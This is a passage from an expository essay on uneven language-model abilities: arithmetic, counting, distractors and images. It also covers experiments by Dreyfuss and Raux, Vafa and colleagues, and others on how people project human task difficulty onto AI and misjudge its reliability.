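The same table was active even when the model predicted the year of volume 36 of a journal whose volume numbers count from 1959, which is 1995. When the researchers swapped in the table entry for 9 plus 9, the predicted year changed to 1998, so the model was using the table to make the prediction. This method is quick and flexible, but it suits short sums. In a sum of two ten-digit numbers, a rough estimate gives the first digits and the table gives the last one, but the digits in between depend on carrying. That may be partly why, when Bie and colleagues asked for only the answer, GPT-5 and its contemporaries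 became less accurate as the numbers got longer.

In multiplication, too, models have trouble with the middle digits. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained very small transformers, the type of network used in language models, to multiply four-digit numbers. A network that saw only questions and answers got about 81% of individual digits right but only about 1% of whole products. It soon learned the first digit and the last two, and later the third from the end, but it never learned the four in the middle. A network with six times as many layers did no better. Someone who checks only the last digit and the rough size of such an answer could easily miss the error.

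However, a network of that size can learn to multiply. Bai and colleagues trained another one on examples that included the written steps, and removed a few more steps in each round until only the questions and answers remained. It then solved all 1,000 test problems correctly without producing any written steps. Its first layer multiplied pairs of digits and stored the results, which the second layer retrieved as needed. A third network, with an extra training signal that made it keep track of the running sum, reached 99% accuracy. So ordinary training fails to find a solution that would fit in the network.

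*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) argues instead that the digits a model must combine are far apart only because it gets them in a single line. If the digits are laid out in a grid, every step involves only neighbouring ones, and a network with 321 adjustable numbers is enough. This fits how children learn to multiply, on paper and in columns. Both explanations can apply to a chatbot, since it gets its numbers in a line and developers train it mainly on ordinary text.

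### One multiplication done three ways

Bai and colleagues give 8331 × 5015 as an example of their training data. The table shows the product calculated one column at a time, starting from the right.

| Column | Products of digits | Total with carry | Digit written | Carried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 1×5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Tens | 3×5 + 1×1 | 16 | 6 | 1 |
| Hundreds | 3×5 + 3×1 + 1×0 | 19 | 9 | 1 |
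| Thousands | 8×5 + 3×1 + 3×0 + 1×5 | 49 | 9 | 4 |
| Ten thousands | 8×1 + 3×0 + 3×5 | 27 | 7 | 2 |
| Hundred thousands | 8×0 + 3×5 | 17 | 7 | 1 |
| Millions | 8×5 | 41 | 1 | 4 |
| Ten millions | none | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The answer is 41,779,965. A model that answers at once has to do all this without writing any of it down. It makes one pass through its layers for each token of the answer, and it has to multiply, add and carry within those passes. The first digit is easy because 8,000 × 5,000 is 40 million, and the last is easy because 1 × 5 is 5. But the 9 in the thousands column depends on ten of the sixteen products in the table.

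A chatbot also writes its answer from left to right, although carrying goes from right to left. (Bai and colleagues avoided this problem by reversing the digits for their networks.) And if the chatbot reads three digits at a time from the left, it splits 8331 into "833" and "1", and 5015 into "501" and "5", so its tokens don't line up with the columns.

With written steps, the same model can proceed like this:

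- 8331 × 5 = 41,655
- 8331 × 10 = 83,310, which makes 124,965 so far
- 8331 × 5,000 = 41,655,000, which makes 41,779,965

Each line requires only multiplying by one digit, adding zeros or adding two numbers, and the model can look back at every result it has written. It can still make mistakes. If it got each of the five results in these lines right 99% of the time, it would get the final answer right about 95% of the time.

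With a calculator tool, the model only has to write something like "8331*5015". Ordinary software multiplies the numbers and returns 41779965, which the model copies into its answer. The model can still fail to use the tool, enter the wrong numbers or copy the result incorrectly.

A typical exercise in a calculus textbook is to find the integral of x·eˣ from 0 to 1. A student has to recognise that it calls for integration by parts, which turns it into the change in x·eˣ from 0 to 1 minus the integral of eˣ over the same range. This gives e − (e − 1) = 1. Many adults never learned this method, and many others have forgotten it. The exercise is easy for a model because textbooks and websites explain the method repeatedly, often with this very example, and the largest whole number involved is 1. By contrast, there are 81 million ways to choose two four-digit numbers, and few of their products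 can have appeared in the training text.

Calculus is hard for people because it takes years of study, but a model has done the equivalent of that study during training. Models have trouble with multiplication because they must keep track of many small results, which people avoid by using paper. This would explain why ChatGPT-4 was more reliable at a triple integral than at multiplying four short decimals. The advantage is limited to calculus with simple numbers, since an integral with limits of 83.31 and 50.15 would require the same difficult arithmetic.

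### Training on answers that can be checked

Predicting text is only the first stage of training. *A Tutorial on LLM Reasoning* (2025) suggests that much of o1's ability comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model tries to solve problems and training strengthens whatever led to a reward. This requires a way to decide which attempts to reward. In mathematics, a program can compare the model's final answer with the known one, and in coding, it can run the model's code to test whether it works. Both checks take so little computation that they can be repeated millions of times. No program can judge as reliably whether an essay is moving or advice about a family quarrel is wise.

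The new training should therefore help most with mathematics and code. *Towards Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a survey of the field, describes o1 as particularly strong in mathematics, coding and scientific problem-solving, and cites near-perfect scores on a Dutch mathematics exam. The rise from 3% to 99.9% on second-letter acronyms also fits this expectation, because a program can check those answers too. But none of this evidence comes from a controlled experiment. OpenAI has not published exactly how it trained o1, and the comparison with GPT-4 can't separate the effect of the rewards from the effect of writing out the steps.

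Checkable answers also aren't enough to make a model good at a task. A program can easily check the number of r's in "cranberry", but developers still have to decide which checkable tasks to train on, and they have good commercial reasons to prefer code to counting letters. People find this confusing because they assume that anyone good at mathematics must already have mastered everything easier. A developer can raise a model's score in mathematics directly, and the model's other abilities may or may not improve as a result.

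### Irrelevant details

In a study called GSM-Symbolic, researchers at Apple altered the word problems of an elementary-school benchmark, in some cases by adding irrelevant details. One problem asks how many kiwis Oliver has if he picks 44 on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The answer is 190, because size doesn't affect the count. A model that subtracts the five smaller kiwis gets 185. According to The Yale Review, every model they tested did substantially worse when the problems contained such details.

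Models probably make this mistake because school problems seldom contain a number the pupil doesn't need. A phrase like "but five of them" usually introduces something to subtract, so a model that follows the usual pattern will subtract the five. If so, the kiwi problem is another case of models doing better on common tasks than on rare ones, although the study wasn't designed to show that.

Irrelevant text still misleads more recent models, even on much harder problems. For *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) wrote two versions of each of sixty graduate-level microeconomics problems, one with an irrelevant passage, typically 37 words long, and one without. Thirty-eight models answered each version five times with a request to explain the answer and five times without. On average, they got 58.7% of the problems right without the passage, and adding it lowered accuracy by about 12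 percentage points. All but one of the models did worse with the passage, and the largest drop was 27 points.

Akimitsu also asked the models to rate how hard each problem was, without solving it. The red herring reduced performance most on the problems that a model had rated as easy.

| Model's own rating of the clean problem | Correct without red herring | Correct with red herring | Never solved without red herring |
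|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest quarter | 66.6% | 49.0% | 14.2% |
| Second quarter | 67.7% | 53.4% | 12.8% |
| Third quarter | 59.4% | 49.1% | 20.4% |
| Hardest quarter | 38.1% | 32.0% | 42.3% |

The last column explains part of this pattern. A red herring can't lower a model's score on a problem it never solves, and such cases were three times as common in the hardest quarter as in the easiest. When Akimitsu left them out, the difference between easy and hard problems shrank and was only borderline significant. The loss of nearly 18 points on the problems rated easiest is still clear, but the evidence that red herrings do the most harm on easy problems is weaker. Akimitsu adds that a human reviewer is least likely to check these problems, but this assumes that people and models agree on which ones are easy, and the ratings come only from models.

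When a problem contained a red herring, models that had to explain their answers gave explanations just as often as they did without one. Their conclusions still followed from their reasoning, but the reasoning was wrong more often, so a reader would have had trouble spotting the errors. Asking for an explanation raised accuracy by about 6 points but did not narrow the accuracy gap between problems with and without a red herring.

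Red herrings in exam questions lowered the accuracy of models that reason by default from 66.5% to 55.1%, and that of models without a reasoning mode from 44.3% to 30.4%. According to Akimitsu, reasoning models have no protection against red herrings, and the data show no clear difference between the two groups' drops in percentage points. However, the first group lost 17% of its correct answers and the second lost 31%, which suggests some protection. Only five models had no reasoning mode, so neither interpretation is secure. The most accurate model, Qwen3.7 Max, was also among the least affected. The experiment doesn't show that the weakness is specific to AI, because no students took the exam and irrelevant details might have misled them too.

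### Pictures

Misread images caused most of the wrong answers in *Humanity's First Exam*, and failures on pictures contrast more starkly with what people can do than any others in this section. Moravec's idea that evolution made seeing effortless explains why people expect a model to count a few coffee mugs correctly, but not why the model fails.

One plausible reason is that a model can misread a picture before its written reasoning begins. It first turns the picture into numbers, and if these encode a cup on the wrong side of a table, the model can reason correctly from them and still give a wrong answer. In a word problem, every fact is in the text, and the model can reread the exact wording. This would explain why extra reasoning improved answers about text much more than answers about pictures.

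People also look at things differently from models. The Yale Review's essay on jagged intelligence says that people actively seek information, while language models passively predict text. A person counting tangled loops follows one at a time, perhaps with a finger, and goes back after losing track. Models that can zoom in on parts of an image or mark the parts they have examined might do better.

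### What written steps and tools have fixed

As of late 2026, models that write out their steps or use tools largely avoid the failures that come from having to calculate in one go. A model with a calculator should get 8331 × 5015 right, and reasoning models can handle simple tasks that are rare on the internet. A model can also count letters by spelling the word out or running a line of code, but some products still answer without doing either. In *SyntaxBench*, accuracy on the length of English words of six tokens or more was 75% with reasoning and 46% without it, although the two groups didn't consist of the same models. Reasoning can also lower accuracy. Qwen3.6-27B recognised palindromes correctly 95.2% of the time without it and 88.6% with it.

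Red herrings and pictures still cause errors in models that reason, and so does counting, which looks even simpler. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, asked 205 models to count a row of identical items without tools, such as the letter a repeated with commas in between. Each model was almost always right up to a certain length and almost always wrong soon after it. The median limit was 50 items and the highest was 627. Claude Fable 5's limit was 317. Claude Sonnet 5's was 89, but it fell to 19 when a different symbol separated the letters.

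Dai and Fan tested 77 models with reasoning on and off, and the median change in the counting limit was zero, although the models wrote about 224 times as much text with reasoning on. Reasoning did help 12 of 13 models keep track of objects that change places, typically allowing them to follow more than four times as many swaps. Dai and Fan explain the difference by what a model can usefully write down. After writing "The ball is now in the left box", a model can find the next swap in the text and continue from there. Writing "Twenty so far" doesn't help it count a row of identical letters, because nothing shows which letter was the twentieth, whereas a person with a pencil can cross letters off.

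A program could count the letters instantly, but the model may first have to copy them into the program. Dai and Fan had two models copy such rows into a tool, and both started to make mistakes after a few hundred items. Software that passes the user's text directly to the program would avoid these copying mistakes. For the multiplication, the model has to copy only eight digits.

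## How people infer ability from one success or failure

People who have seen a chatbot succeed at one task and fail at another have to use those results to guess how it will do on the next. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) argue that people make this guess much as they would about a person, which would explain why one silly mistake or one impressive answer can mislead them. The two economists tested this in two laboratory experiments on school mathematics and a field experiment on a chatbot for parents.

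### How test answers reveal ability

Schools have a similar problem when they judge a pupil from a few dozen test questions. Most modern tests rely on item response theory, a family of statistical models in which the chance of success rises with the pupil's ability and falls with the difficulty of the question. In one common version,

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

A pupil whose ability equals the difficulty of a question has a 50% chance of getting it right. The chance rises to 88% if the pupil's ability is two units above the difficulty, and falls to 12% if it is two units below.

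Because a single number stands for the pupil's ability, every answer is evidence about how the pupil would do on all the other questions. The strength of that evidence depends on the question's difficulty. Almost everyone gets an easy question right, so a right answer means little, but a wrong one suggests low ability because able pupils hardly ever give one. On a hard question, a right answer suggests high ability and a wrong one means little. Dreyfuss and Raux call this the "Ability Model" and assume that people use a rough version of it to judge each other.

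To judge an AI in the same way, people also need to know how hard each task is for the AI. They usually don't, so they fall back on how hard it is for people, which is human projection. Dreyfuss and Raux treat this as a matter of degree:

perceived difficulty = λ × human difficulty + (1 − λ) × model difficulty

Here λ is 0 for someone who doesn't project at all and 1 for someone who projects fully. If 90% of people fail a problem and the AI fails it 20% of the time, someone with a λ of one half will treat the problem as having a 55% failure rate. With a λ of 0, they would reason about ability in the same way but use the AI's own order of difficulty, which would do much less harm.

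### The inference in numbers

Suppose a solver is either able or weak, and someone thinks both equally likely before seeing any results. Able solvers pass 98% of easy tasks and 70% of hard ones, while weak solvers pass 80% and 10%, respectively.

If the solver fails an easy task, the chance that it is able falls. The able type fails easy tasks 2% of the time and the weak type 20%, so by Bayes' rule the chance drops from 50% to 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.20), or 9%. The expected success rate on hard tasks is 0.09 × 70% + 0.91 × 10%, or about 15%. The table gives the rounded results for all four possible observations.

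| Observation | Chance that the solver is able | Expected success on easy tasks | Expected success on hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 50% | 89% | 40% |
| Success on an easy task | 55% | 90% | 43% |
| Failure on an easy task | 9% | 82% | 15% |
| Success on a hard task | 88% | 96% | 63% |
| Failure on a hard task | 25% | 85% | 25% |

These conclusions are right if the solver is one of the two types. But suppose it is an AI that passes 82% of easy tasks and 82% of hard ones. Someone who has seen it fail an easy task will expect it to pass 15% of the hard ones, underestimating it by 67 percentage points. Someone who has seen it pass a hard task will expect it to pass 96% of the easy ones, but it will fail them more than four times as often as they expect.

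Seeing more results doesn't necessarily make people's estimates more accurate. Suppose one person watches the AI attempt ten easy tasks, another watches it attempt ten hard ones, and each sees eight successes. The first will be 95% sure that the AI is weak and expect it to pass 13% of hard tasks. The second will be almost certain that it is able and expect it to pass 98% of easy tasks. The AI did equally well on both sets, so both people have become more confident of something false.

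### What people expected of ChatGPT

The laboratory experiments used multiple-choice problems from an international mathematics test for pupils from fourth grade to the end of high school. Dreyfuss and Raux gave 414 of them to adults recruited online, collecting an average of 41.5 answers per problem, and defined human difficulty as the share of wrong answers. They then gave each problem once to the August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5. ChatGPT got 82% right, and people got 67%. People's success rate fell from about 95% on the easiest tenth of the problems to about 21% on the hardest tenth, but ChatGPT failed around a fifth of the problems at every level, so human difficulty barely predicted which ones it would get wrong.

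Next, 222 people predicted how a randomly chosen person had done on some of the problems, and 911 others predicted how ChatGPT had done. Participants tried to solve each problem before predicting and could earn a bonus for accuracy. Neither group heard about the other, so the instructions did not encourage people to compare ChatGPT with humans.

On average, participants gave ChatGPT an 80% chance of success, which was almost exactly right. But their predictions ranged from about 90% on the easiest problems to about 65% on the hardest, so they overestimated it on easy problems and underestimated it on hard ones. For every 10-point rise in human difficulty, the predicted success rate fell by 3.2 points for ChatGPT and by 6.5 points for a person. The correct figure for a person is 10 points by definition, so participants underestimated how much difficulty matters even for other people.

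The smaller fall for ChatGPT could mean that people project only partly, or that they project fully but think of ChatGPT as someone who is very good at mathematics. To distinguish the two, Dreyfuss and Raux looked at the most optimistic tenth of the participants who had predicted a person's results. These participants' predictions started at about the same level as those for ChatGPT and fell by 3.5 points for every 10 points of difficulty. This fits the second explanation. However, 43% of the predictions for ChatGPT were exactly 100%, the top of the scale, and such a limit makes any two sets of optimistic predictions look more alike.

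The predictions accounted for 39% of the variation in human performance but only 0.2% of the variation in ChatGPT's. That comparison exaggerates the difference, because the outcome was an average of many answers for people but a single answer for ChatGPT, though 0.2% is still close to zero. On these problems, someone who ignored difficulty and always predicted 82% would have done better than most participants.

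### How much one result changed

In the last part of the experiment, participants predicted the result on one hard problem, saw how the person or ChatGPT had done on a different problem, and then predicted the result on the first problem again. The preregistration, *Human learning about AI performance*, specified four conditions, in which the other problem was either easy or hard for people and the result was either a success or a failure. The table gives the differences that the economists' estimates imply.

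| Effect on the second prediction | Predicting a person | Predicting ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Extra rise after a hard success, compared with an easy success | 16 points | 13 points |
| Extra fall after an easy failure, compared with a hard failure | 11 points | 5 points |

All four differences are in the direction the ability model predicts. In the example with two types of solver, the gap is about 20 points for successes and 10 for failures, so a larger effect for successes is not surprising in itself.

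The smaller effect is the better evidence that people infer general ability. Participants lowered their predictions more after an easy failure than after a hard one, though the gap was only 5 points. They were always predicting a hard problem, so someone who only considered how ChatGPT had done on similar problems would have lowered the prediction more after a hard failure. Their response is therefore difficult to explain without some idea of general ability. The effect of successes is weaker evidence because someone who only considered similar problems would also raise the prediction more after a hard success, as participants did.

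In an interview for MIT IDE's *New Research Highlights the Psychology, Policy of AI and Algorithms* (2025), Raux said that people overreact to hard successes and easy mistakes. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), participants learned from an AI's results on grammar, travel and questions about images. They revised their estimates of its accuracy in the right direction, but only by about half as much as Bayes' rule required. These findings can both be true because people may react too weakly to results in general and still react more to an easy failure than to a hard one, even though the difficulty should have made no difference for ChatGPT.

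### Why projection leads to all-or-nothing adoption

Projection has a more surprising consequence when people choose which tasks to give an AI, because they then see its results only on those tasks. Suppose a firm's employees get 78% of its easy tasks and 23% of its hard ones right, while an AI gets 66% of each right. The firm should give the hard tasks to the AI and the easy ones to its employees.

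A firm that fully projects human difficulty onto AI can't settle on giving the AI only the hard tasks. It sees the AI get 66% of them right, compared with 23% for employees, and concludes that the AI has more ability. A person with more ability would also do better on the easy tasks, so the firm gives the AI those too. If the firm had started by giving the AI only the easy tasks, it would have seen the AI get 66% right, compared with 78% for employees, concluded that the AI has less ability, and returned all the tasks to employees. Using no AI is always stable, because the firm then sees no results that could correct a low opinion of the AI.

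Once the AI does all the tasks, the firm sees that it gets 66% of both the easy and the hard ones right. No single level of ability can explain this if hard tasks are harder for everyone. Dreyfuss and Raux assume that the firm then believes whichever level fits the results best, and that it keeps giving the AI all the tasks if that level is above the employees'. Economists call this a Berk-Nash equilibrium, in which the decision is the best one given the belief, and the belief fits the results of that decision better than the available alternatives, even if it fits poorly. With the formula from item response theory, the best-fitting ability in this case implies that the AI gets 90% of easy tasks and 42% of hard ones right. This ability is above the employees', so the firm keeps using the AI for every task, although employees would do the easy ones better.

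The same reasoning applies while AI is improving. A firm that projects human ideas of difficulty onto AI starts using it too late, because the firm waits until the AI seems better overall, and then uses it for too many tasks.

### The experiment with sixty decisions

Dreyfuss and Raux used these success rates in their second laboratory experiment. Participants made 60 decisions, half about easy problems and half about hard ones. Each time, they gave the problem either to a randomly chosen person or to the AI, saw whether the answer was right, and earned three cents if it was. At the end, they chose between people and the AI for ten more problems of each kind. The success rates determine the expected scores for this final decision.

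| Final choice | Expected right answers out of 20 |
|---|---|
| People for both kinds | 10.1 |
| AI for easy problems only | 8.9 |
| AI for hard problems only | 14.4 |
| AI for both kinds | 13.2 |

The economists expected people to project more if the AI seemed human. One group met "Morgan", an AI with a name and a human-like logo, whose sample answer appeared on the screen as if someone were typing it. The other group met a "black box", and the instructions avoided wording that might suggest a person. Both groups saw the results of the same AI. In the first group, 34% chose Morgan for both easy and hard problems, while 15% of the second group chose the black box for both. The best choice was to use the AI only for hard problems, which 55% of the Morgan group and 73% of the black-box group did.

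These percentages come from a second round of the experiment with only 117 people, so the difference in full adoption is between about 20 people in one group and 9 in the other. The planned sample for *Dynamic AI Adoption under Anthropomorphic Beliefs* (Raux, 2024) was 300 to 320 participants, and the first round had 309. The black box reduced full adoption in that round too, but it didn't lead more people to the best choice. The economists found that many participants had misjudged which problems people find harder, so they sensibly repeated the experiment with the problems labelled "grade school" and "high school". But the evidence is stronger for the effect on full adoption than for the improvement in people's choices, which appeared only in the small, unplanned second round.

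The results also fit the theory less well than the headline figures suggest. Even with Morgan, 55% of participants settled on giving the AI only the hard problems, which someone who projects fully would never do. Dreyfuss and Raux allow for this by assuming that only some people project fully.

Participants' beliefs are harder to reconcile with full projection. The Morgan group initially expected the AI to get 89% of easy problems and 79% of hard ones right. After 60 decisions, their average estimates were 71% and 70%, close to the true 66% for both and far from the 90% and 42% in the theoretical case. On average, participants had learned that the AI was about equally good at both kinds. They also believed that people would get 72% of the easy problems right, when the true figure was 78%, so they saw Morgan and people as about equally good at those problems. Given these beliefs, it was natural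 to choose Morgan for everything.

By the end, the black-box group expected the AI to solve 61% of easy problems, a lower estimate than the other group's, and expected people to solve 69%. The human-like presentation may therefore have increased full adoption partly by improving people's opinion of the AI in general. When the economists controlled for participants' initial beliefs, the difference in full adoption was still about 20 points, but final beliefs matter more to a final decision.

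Correlations between beliefs are more direct evidence of projection. In the first round, participants who thought highly of Morgan on easy problems also tended to think highly of it on hard ones, and this was still true after 60 decisions. In the black-box group, the correlation was weaker from the start and no longer significant by the end, as one would expect if a human-like presentation encourages people to think in terms of one general ability. However, the final difference between the two groups' correlations could be due to chance. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) used item response theory to model people's beliefs about AI teammates and found that people expected an AI's abilities to be highly correlated even after seeing evidence that they weren't.

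Using the AI for everything was also a small mistake in this experiment. It lost people 1.2 right answers out of 20, while not using it at all would have lost them 4.3. For someone deciding whether to use a capable but uneven AI, rejecting it altogether could be the bigger mistake. Raux's plan mentions a companion experiment on people who do this, to follow if time and budget allowed.

### Strange answers from a parenting chatbot

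The field experiment was about another kind of projection. People may assume that two questions that look alike to them also look alike to an AI, and that an AI that confuses two very different questions must be incompetent. Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData.org, makes such mistakes. It matches a parent's question to the closest one in a prepared set and displays the answer to that one. Staff have checked the answers, so Dewey's typical error is to give good advice that answers a different question.

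One parent asked "What's the best car seat to buy?" and got advice on brands of baby food. Another asked "Which is the best car seat" and was told that the back seat is the safest place to install one. Neither parent could use the answer, but the second answer was at least about car seats. Dreyfuss and Raux asked parents how likely a reasonable human would be to misunderstand the question in the same way. The median reply was 0.5% for the baby food answer and 13% for the back seat answer. They selected five such pairs from real conversations, in which the two answers had the same median rating for usefulness but differed in how reasonable they seemed.

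They then showed five conversations to each of 905 people who had young children, were expecting one or were trying to conceive. The first three answers were useful and the last two were useless. The useless answers were more reasonable for one group and stranger for the other. Both groups lowered their opinion of Dewey, but its estimated accuracy fell 80% more in the group that saw the stranger answers, and trust fell 75% more. After just the first useless answer, that group's estimate of Dewey's accuracy was about 14 points lower than the other group's.

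At the end, participants could choose a link to Dewey or to a collection of parenting articles. Of those who had seen the reasonable errors, 49% chose Dewey, compared with 39% of those who had seen the strange ones. The economists also matched internet addresses to check who asked Dewey a question within three weeks. About 15 people (3.3%) in the first group and 6 (1.3%) in the second did, so the effect on actual use is much less certain than the effect on trust.

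In all five pairs, parents rated the stranger answer slightly less useful on average, by 0.14 to 0.57 points on a five-point scale. None of these differences was statistically significant, but only about 26 parents rated each answer, so a real difference could easily have gone unnoticed. The economists still found clear effects after accounting for the ratings, and such small differences seem unlikely to explain a 14-point gap.

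It is less clear that participants were wrong to react this way. Dreyfuss and Raux argue that a strange error is weak evidence of Dewey's ability, because the chatbot always displays the answer that its similarity measure ranks highest, and parents rated most of its answers as very useful. But someone who sees it answer a question about car seats with advice on baby food might reasonably suspect that the measure is crude. Settling this would require checking whether chatbots that make stranger errors also make more errors overall.

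A strange recommendation may also make people less willing to listen to the next one. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), participants estimated probabilities and could revise their estimates after a recommendation from an AI. They normally did so in 22.0% of cases, but in only 10.7% when the previous recommendation had contradicted something they were almost sure of and had barely changed their minds. This is weak evidence, because many of the cases in the second group came from people who seldom revise their estimates, and the results were mixed once the analysis controlled for such differences.

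In the MIT IDE interview, Raux suggested that developers could train chatbots with more weight on the mistakes that damage trust most. That would make people more willing to use a chatbot that is mostly right. It could also make the remaining mistakes harder to catch, because strange mistakes are the easiest to notice. A parent who asks about car seats won't act on advice about baby food, but might act on wrong advice about car seats.

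### When projection is a reasonable guess

In Dreyfuss and Raux's account, people start from human difficulty and adjust it using whatever they can observe about the AI. Dreyfuss and Raux don't claim that this projection is irrational. A typical user knows a lot about what people find hard but doesn't know which tasks resemble an AI's training data. The weight on human difficulty, λ, rises as the observations of the AI become less reliable. If their variance is three times the variance of the person's initial guess, λ is 3 / (3 + 1), or 75%. Someone could instead ignore human difficulty and learn the AI's success rate on each kind of task separately. This would avoid the errors of projection, but it would take many more observations, and in the meantime the person might not use an AI that would have helped.

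People seem to start from their own choices when they predict an AI's. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), participants assumed that an AI would choose as they would, about as strongly as they assumed this of other people. Their predictions were considerably more accurate for other people, so the assumption worked less well for AI.

How well human difficulty predicts an AI's accuracy depends on the AI. Dreyfuss and Raux also gave the 414 mathematics problems to Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, and its accuracy fell by about 3 points for every 10 points of human difficulty. Participants had expected ChatGPT's accuracy to fall by 3.2 points, so they would have been nearly right about how Bard's accuracy changed with difficulty, but too optimistic about its overall accuracy. GPT-4 got about 98% of the easiest problems right and only slightly fewer of the hard ones.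 Someone who expected it to get 65% of the hardest problems right would have badly underestimated it, but could not have overestimated it by much on the easy ones.

The main experiments therefore show projection where it is most misleading, because the AI's errors were unrelated to how hard people find a task. Human difficulty often predicts model failure on average, so projection should usually do less harm than it did there. The economists say that their figures for ChatGPT 3.5 don't describe the latest models, and that their argument is about how people form expectations. Those expectations may have changed too. Only about a quarter of the participants who judged ChatGPT in the late 2023 experiment had ever used AI, and regular users have seen many more of its successes and failures.

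### Tests with other AI systems

An earlier study, independent of the work on ChatGPT, also found that easy mistakes look worse. In *How Accurate Does It Feel?* (2023), people watched one of three programs classify 30 sentences. Each program made eight mistakes, but participants thought the program was less accurate if its mistakes were on easy sentences than if they were on difficult or impossible ones.

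This result has a simpler explanation than inference about ability. Participants may have thought the program more accurate because they didn't notice its mistakes on harder sentences. When a sentence was difficult, they tended to assume the program was right. On impossible sentences, 67% of their judgements agreed with the program, even though it got eight out of ten wrong. Unnoticed mistakes can't explain the results for ChatGPT, because Dreyfuss and Raux told participants whether each answer was correct.

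The closest test with a newer kind of AI found that whether errors fell on easy or hard tasks had no clear effect on what people were willing to pay to use it. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from a written description. The simplest diagrams had three connected boxes, and the most complex had seven boxes and a fork. The tool made one, three or five errors, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid to use the tool on new diagrams, earning 50 cents for each success.

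More errors led to lower bids, which averaged 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. The difficulty of the diagrams made little difference. Bids averaged 23 cents after errors on easy diagrams and 25 cents after errors on hard ones, a gap that was not statistically significant and was smaller than the researchers had expected. But errors on easy diagrams did lower people's general expectations of AI more than errors on hard ones, according to a questionnaire given before and after the task.

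The bids contradict the mathematics experiment less than they seem to, because Anthis and colleagues could have missed an effect of the same size. In the mathematics experiment, a failure on an easy problem lowered predictions for ChatGPT by about 5 points more than a failure on a hard one. A 5-point drop in the chance of winning 50 cents is worth 2.5 cents, and Anthis and colleagues chose their sample size to detect differences of about 5 cents.

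The two experiments also gave people different opportunities to learn. In the mathematics experiment, participants saw a single result and had to guess what it meant for other problems. In the diagram experiment, they saw ten results, ordered roughly from simple to complex or the reverse, so they could see that the tool failed on simple diagrams and managed complex ones. Anthis and colleagues suggest that an unusual pattern of errors puts people off less if they can see the pattern clearly. Their example is the pocket calculator, which is superhuman at arithmetic and can do nothing else, yet people rely on it without hesitation because they know exactly what it can do.

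## How people extend a result from one subject to another

In Dreyfuss and Raux's laboratory experiments, the problems all came from school mathematics, so they differed mainly in difficulty. In everyday use, people also draw conclusions from one subject to another. Someone who has seen a chatbot explain a rental contract may then ask it about taxes. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied such inferences across 79 kinds of task. They call the rule that people follow the human generalization function, written b(x | x′, f). It gives a person's belief that model f will answer question x correctly, once the person has seen the model's answer to question x′.

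### Scores on a test and scores in use

A benchmark puts the same questions to every model. Let p(x) be the share of the test that question x makes up, and let t(x) be 1 if the model answers it correctly and 0 if it doesn't. Adding up over all the questions gives

score on a fixed test = Σ p(x) × t(x)

In use, people decide which questions a model gets, and their choice depends on what they think of the model. Vafa and colleagues therefore replace p(x) with h(x | f), the share of question x among the questions that people give to model f:

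score in use = Σ h(x | f) × t(x)

A model that correctly answers everything another model does, and more, can't score lower on a fixed test, but it can score lower when users choose which questions to give it. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with two models. Model A can only do arithmetic. Model B can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which students learn first. Suppose there are 100 questions of each kind. Users find this out about A and only give it the arithmetic questions. They see B succeed at arithmetic and multivariable calculus, assume that it can do all mathematics, and give it all 300 questions. A answers every question it is given correctly, but B gets a third of its questions wrong.

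| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers in arithmetic | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Right answers in single-variable calculus | 0 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Right answers in multivariable calculus | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Score on a fixed test of all 300 questions | 33% | 67% |
| Questions that users give it | 100 | 300 |
| Score in use | 100% | 67% |

B, the more capable model, does worse in use because its users ask it 100 questions that it can't answer. It gives them 200 right answers and 100 wrong ones, while A gives its users 100 right answers. The two models are equally useful if a wrong answer does exactly as much harm as a right one does good. B is the better choice if a wrong answer does less harm than that, and A is better if it does more.

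The score in use also leaves out missed opportunities, so it reflects overestimation but not underestimation. If B's users had seen it fail at single-variable calculus and then trusted it only with arithmetic, B would have scored 100%, even though the users would have worked through 100 multivariable problems by hand unnecessarily.

Vafa and colleagues prove that such a reversal is possible whenever the better model gets at least one question wrong and the worse model gets at least one right, which is true of almost any two models. If people ask the better model only a question it fails, and the worse model only a question it passes, the better model scores 0% and the worse one 100%. Real users don't choose questions this way, and the proof doesn't show how often they would reverse the order. That depends on what they infer from the answers they see.

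### The survey

Vafa and colleagues asked people recruited online to estimate how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. They then showed the respondents how a model had done on a different question and let them revise their estimate. The survey did not name a model. Its 16,347 questions came from 57 tests in MMLU, on subjects such as law and literature, and from 22 sets of puzzles in BIG-Bench Hard, a benchmark of tasks that its makers chose because they were difficult for language models.

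For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, the answer to one didn't change people's estimate for the other. This is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the ability model, in which every answer is evidence about every question. Some respondents may have thought a change too small to enter. But people evidently don't take a correct answer about a television sitcom as a sign that a model can do arithmetic.

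Random pairs taught the researchers so little that they ran the survey in stages, using the results of each stage to pick pairs for the next that were more likely to change people's minds. They collected 18,972 judgments. Because of this selection, beliefs changed in a much larger share of the judgments than they would have with random pairs.

Wrong answers changed beliefs more often than right ones. For 10,000 random pairs, a model trained on the survey predicted a change with an average probability of 0.46 after a wrong answer and 0.32 after a right one. A wrong answer is more informative to anyone who expected a right one, so the difference needn't be a bias against AI.

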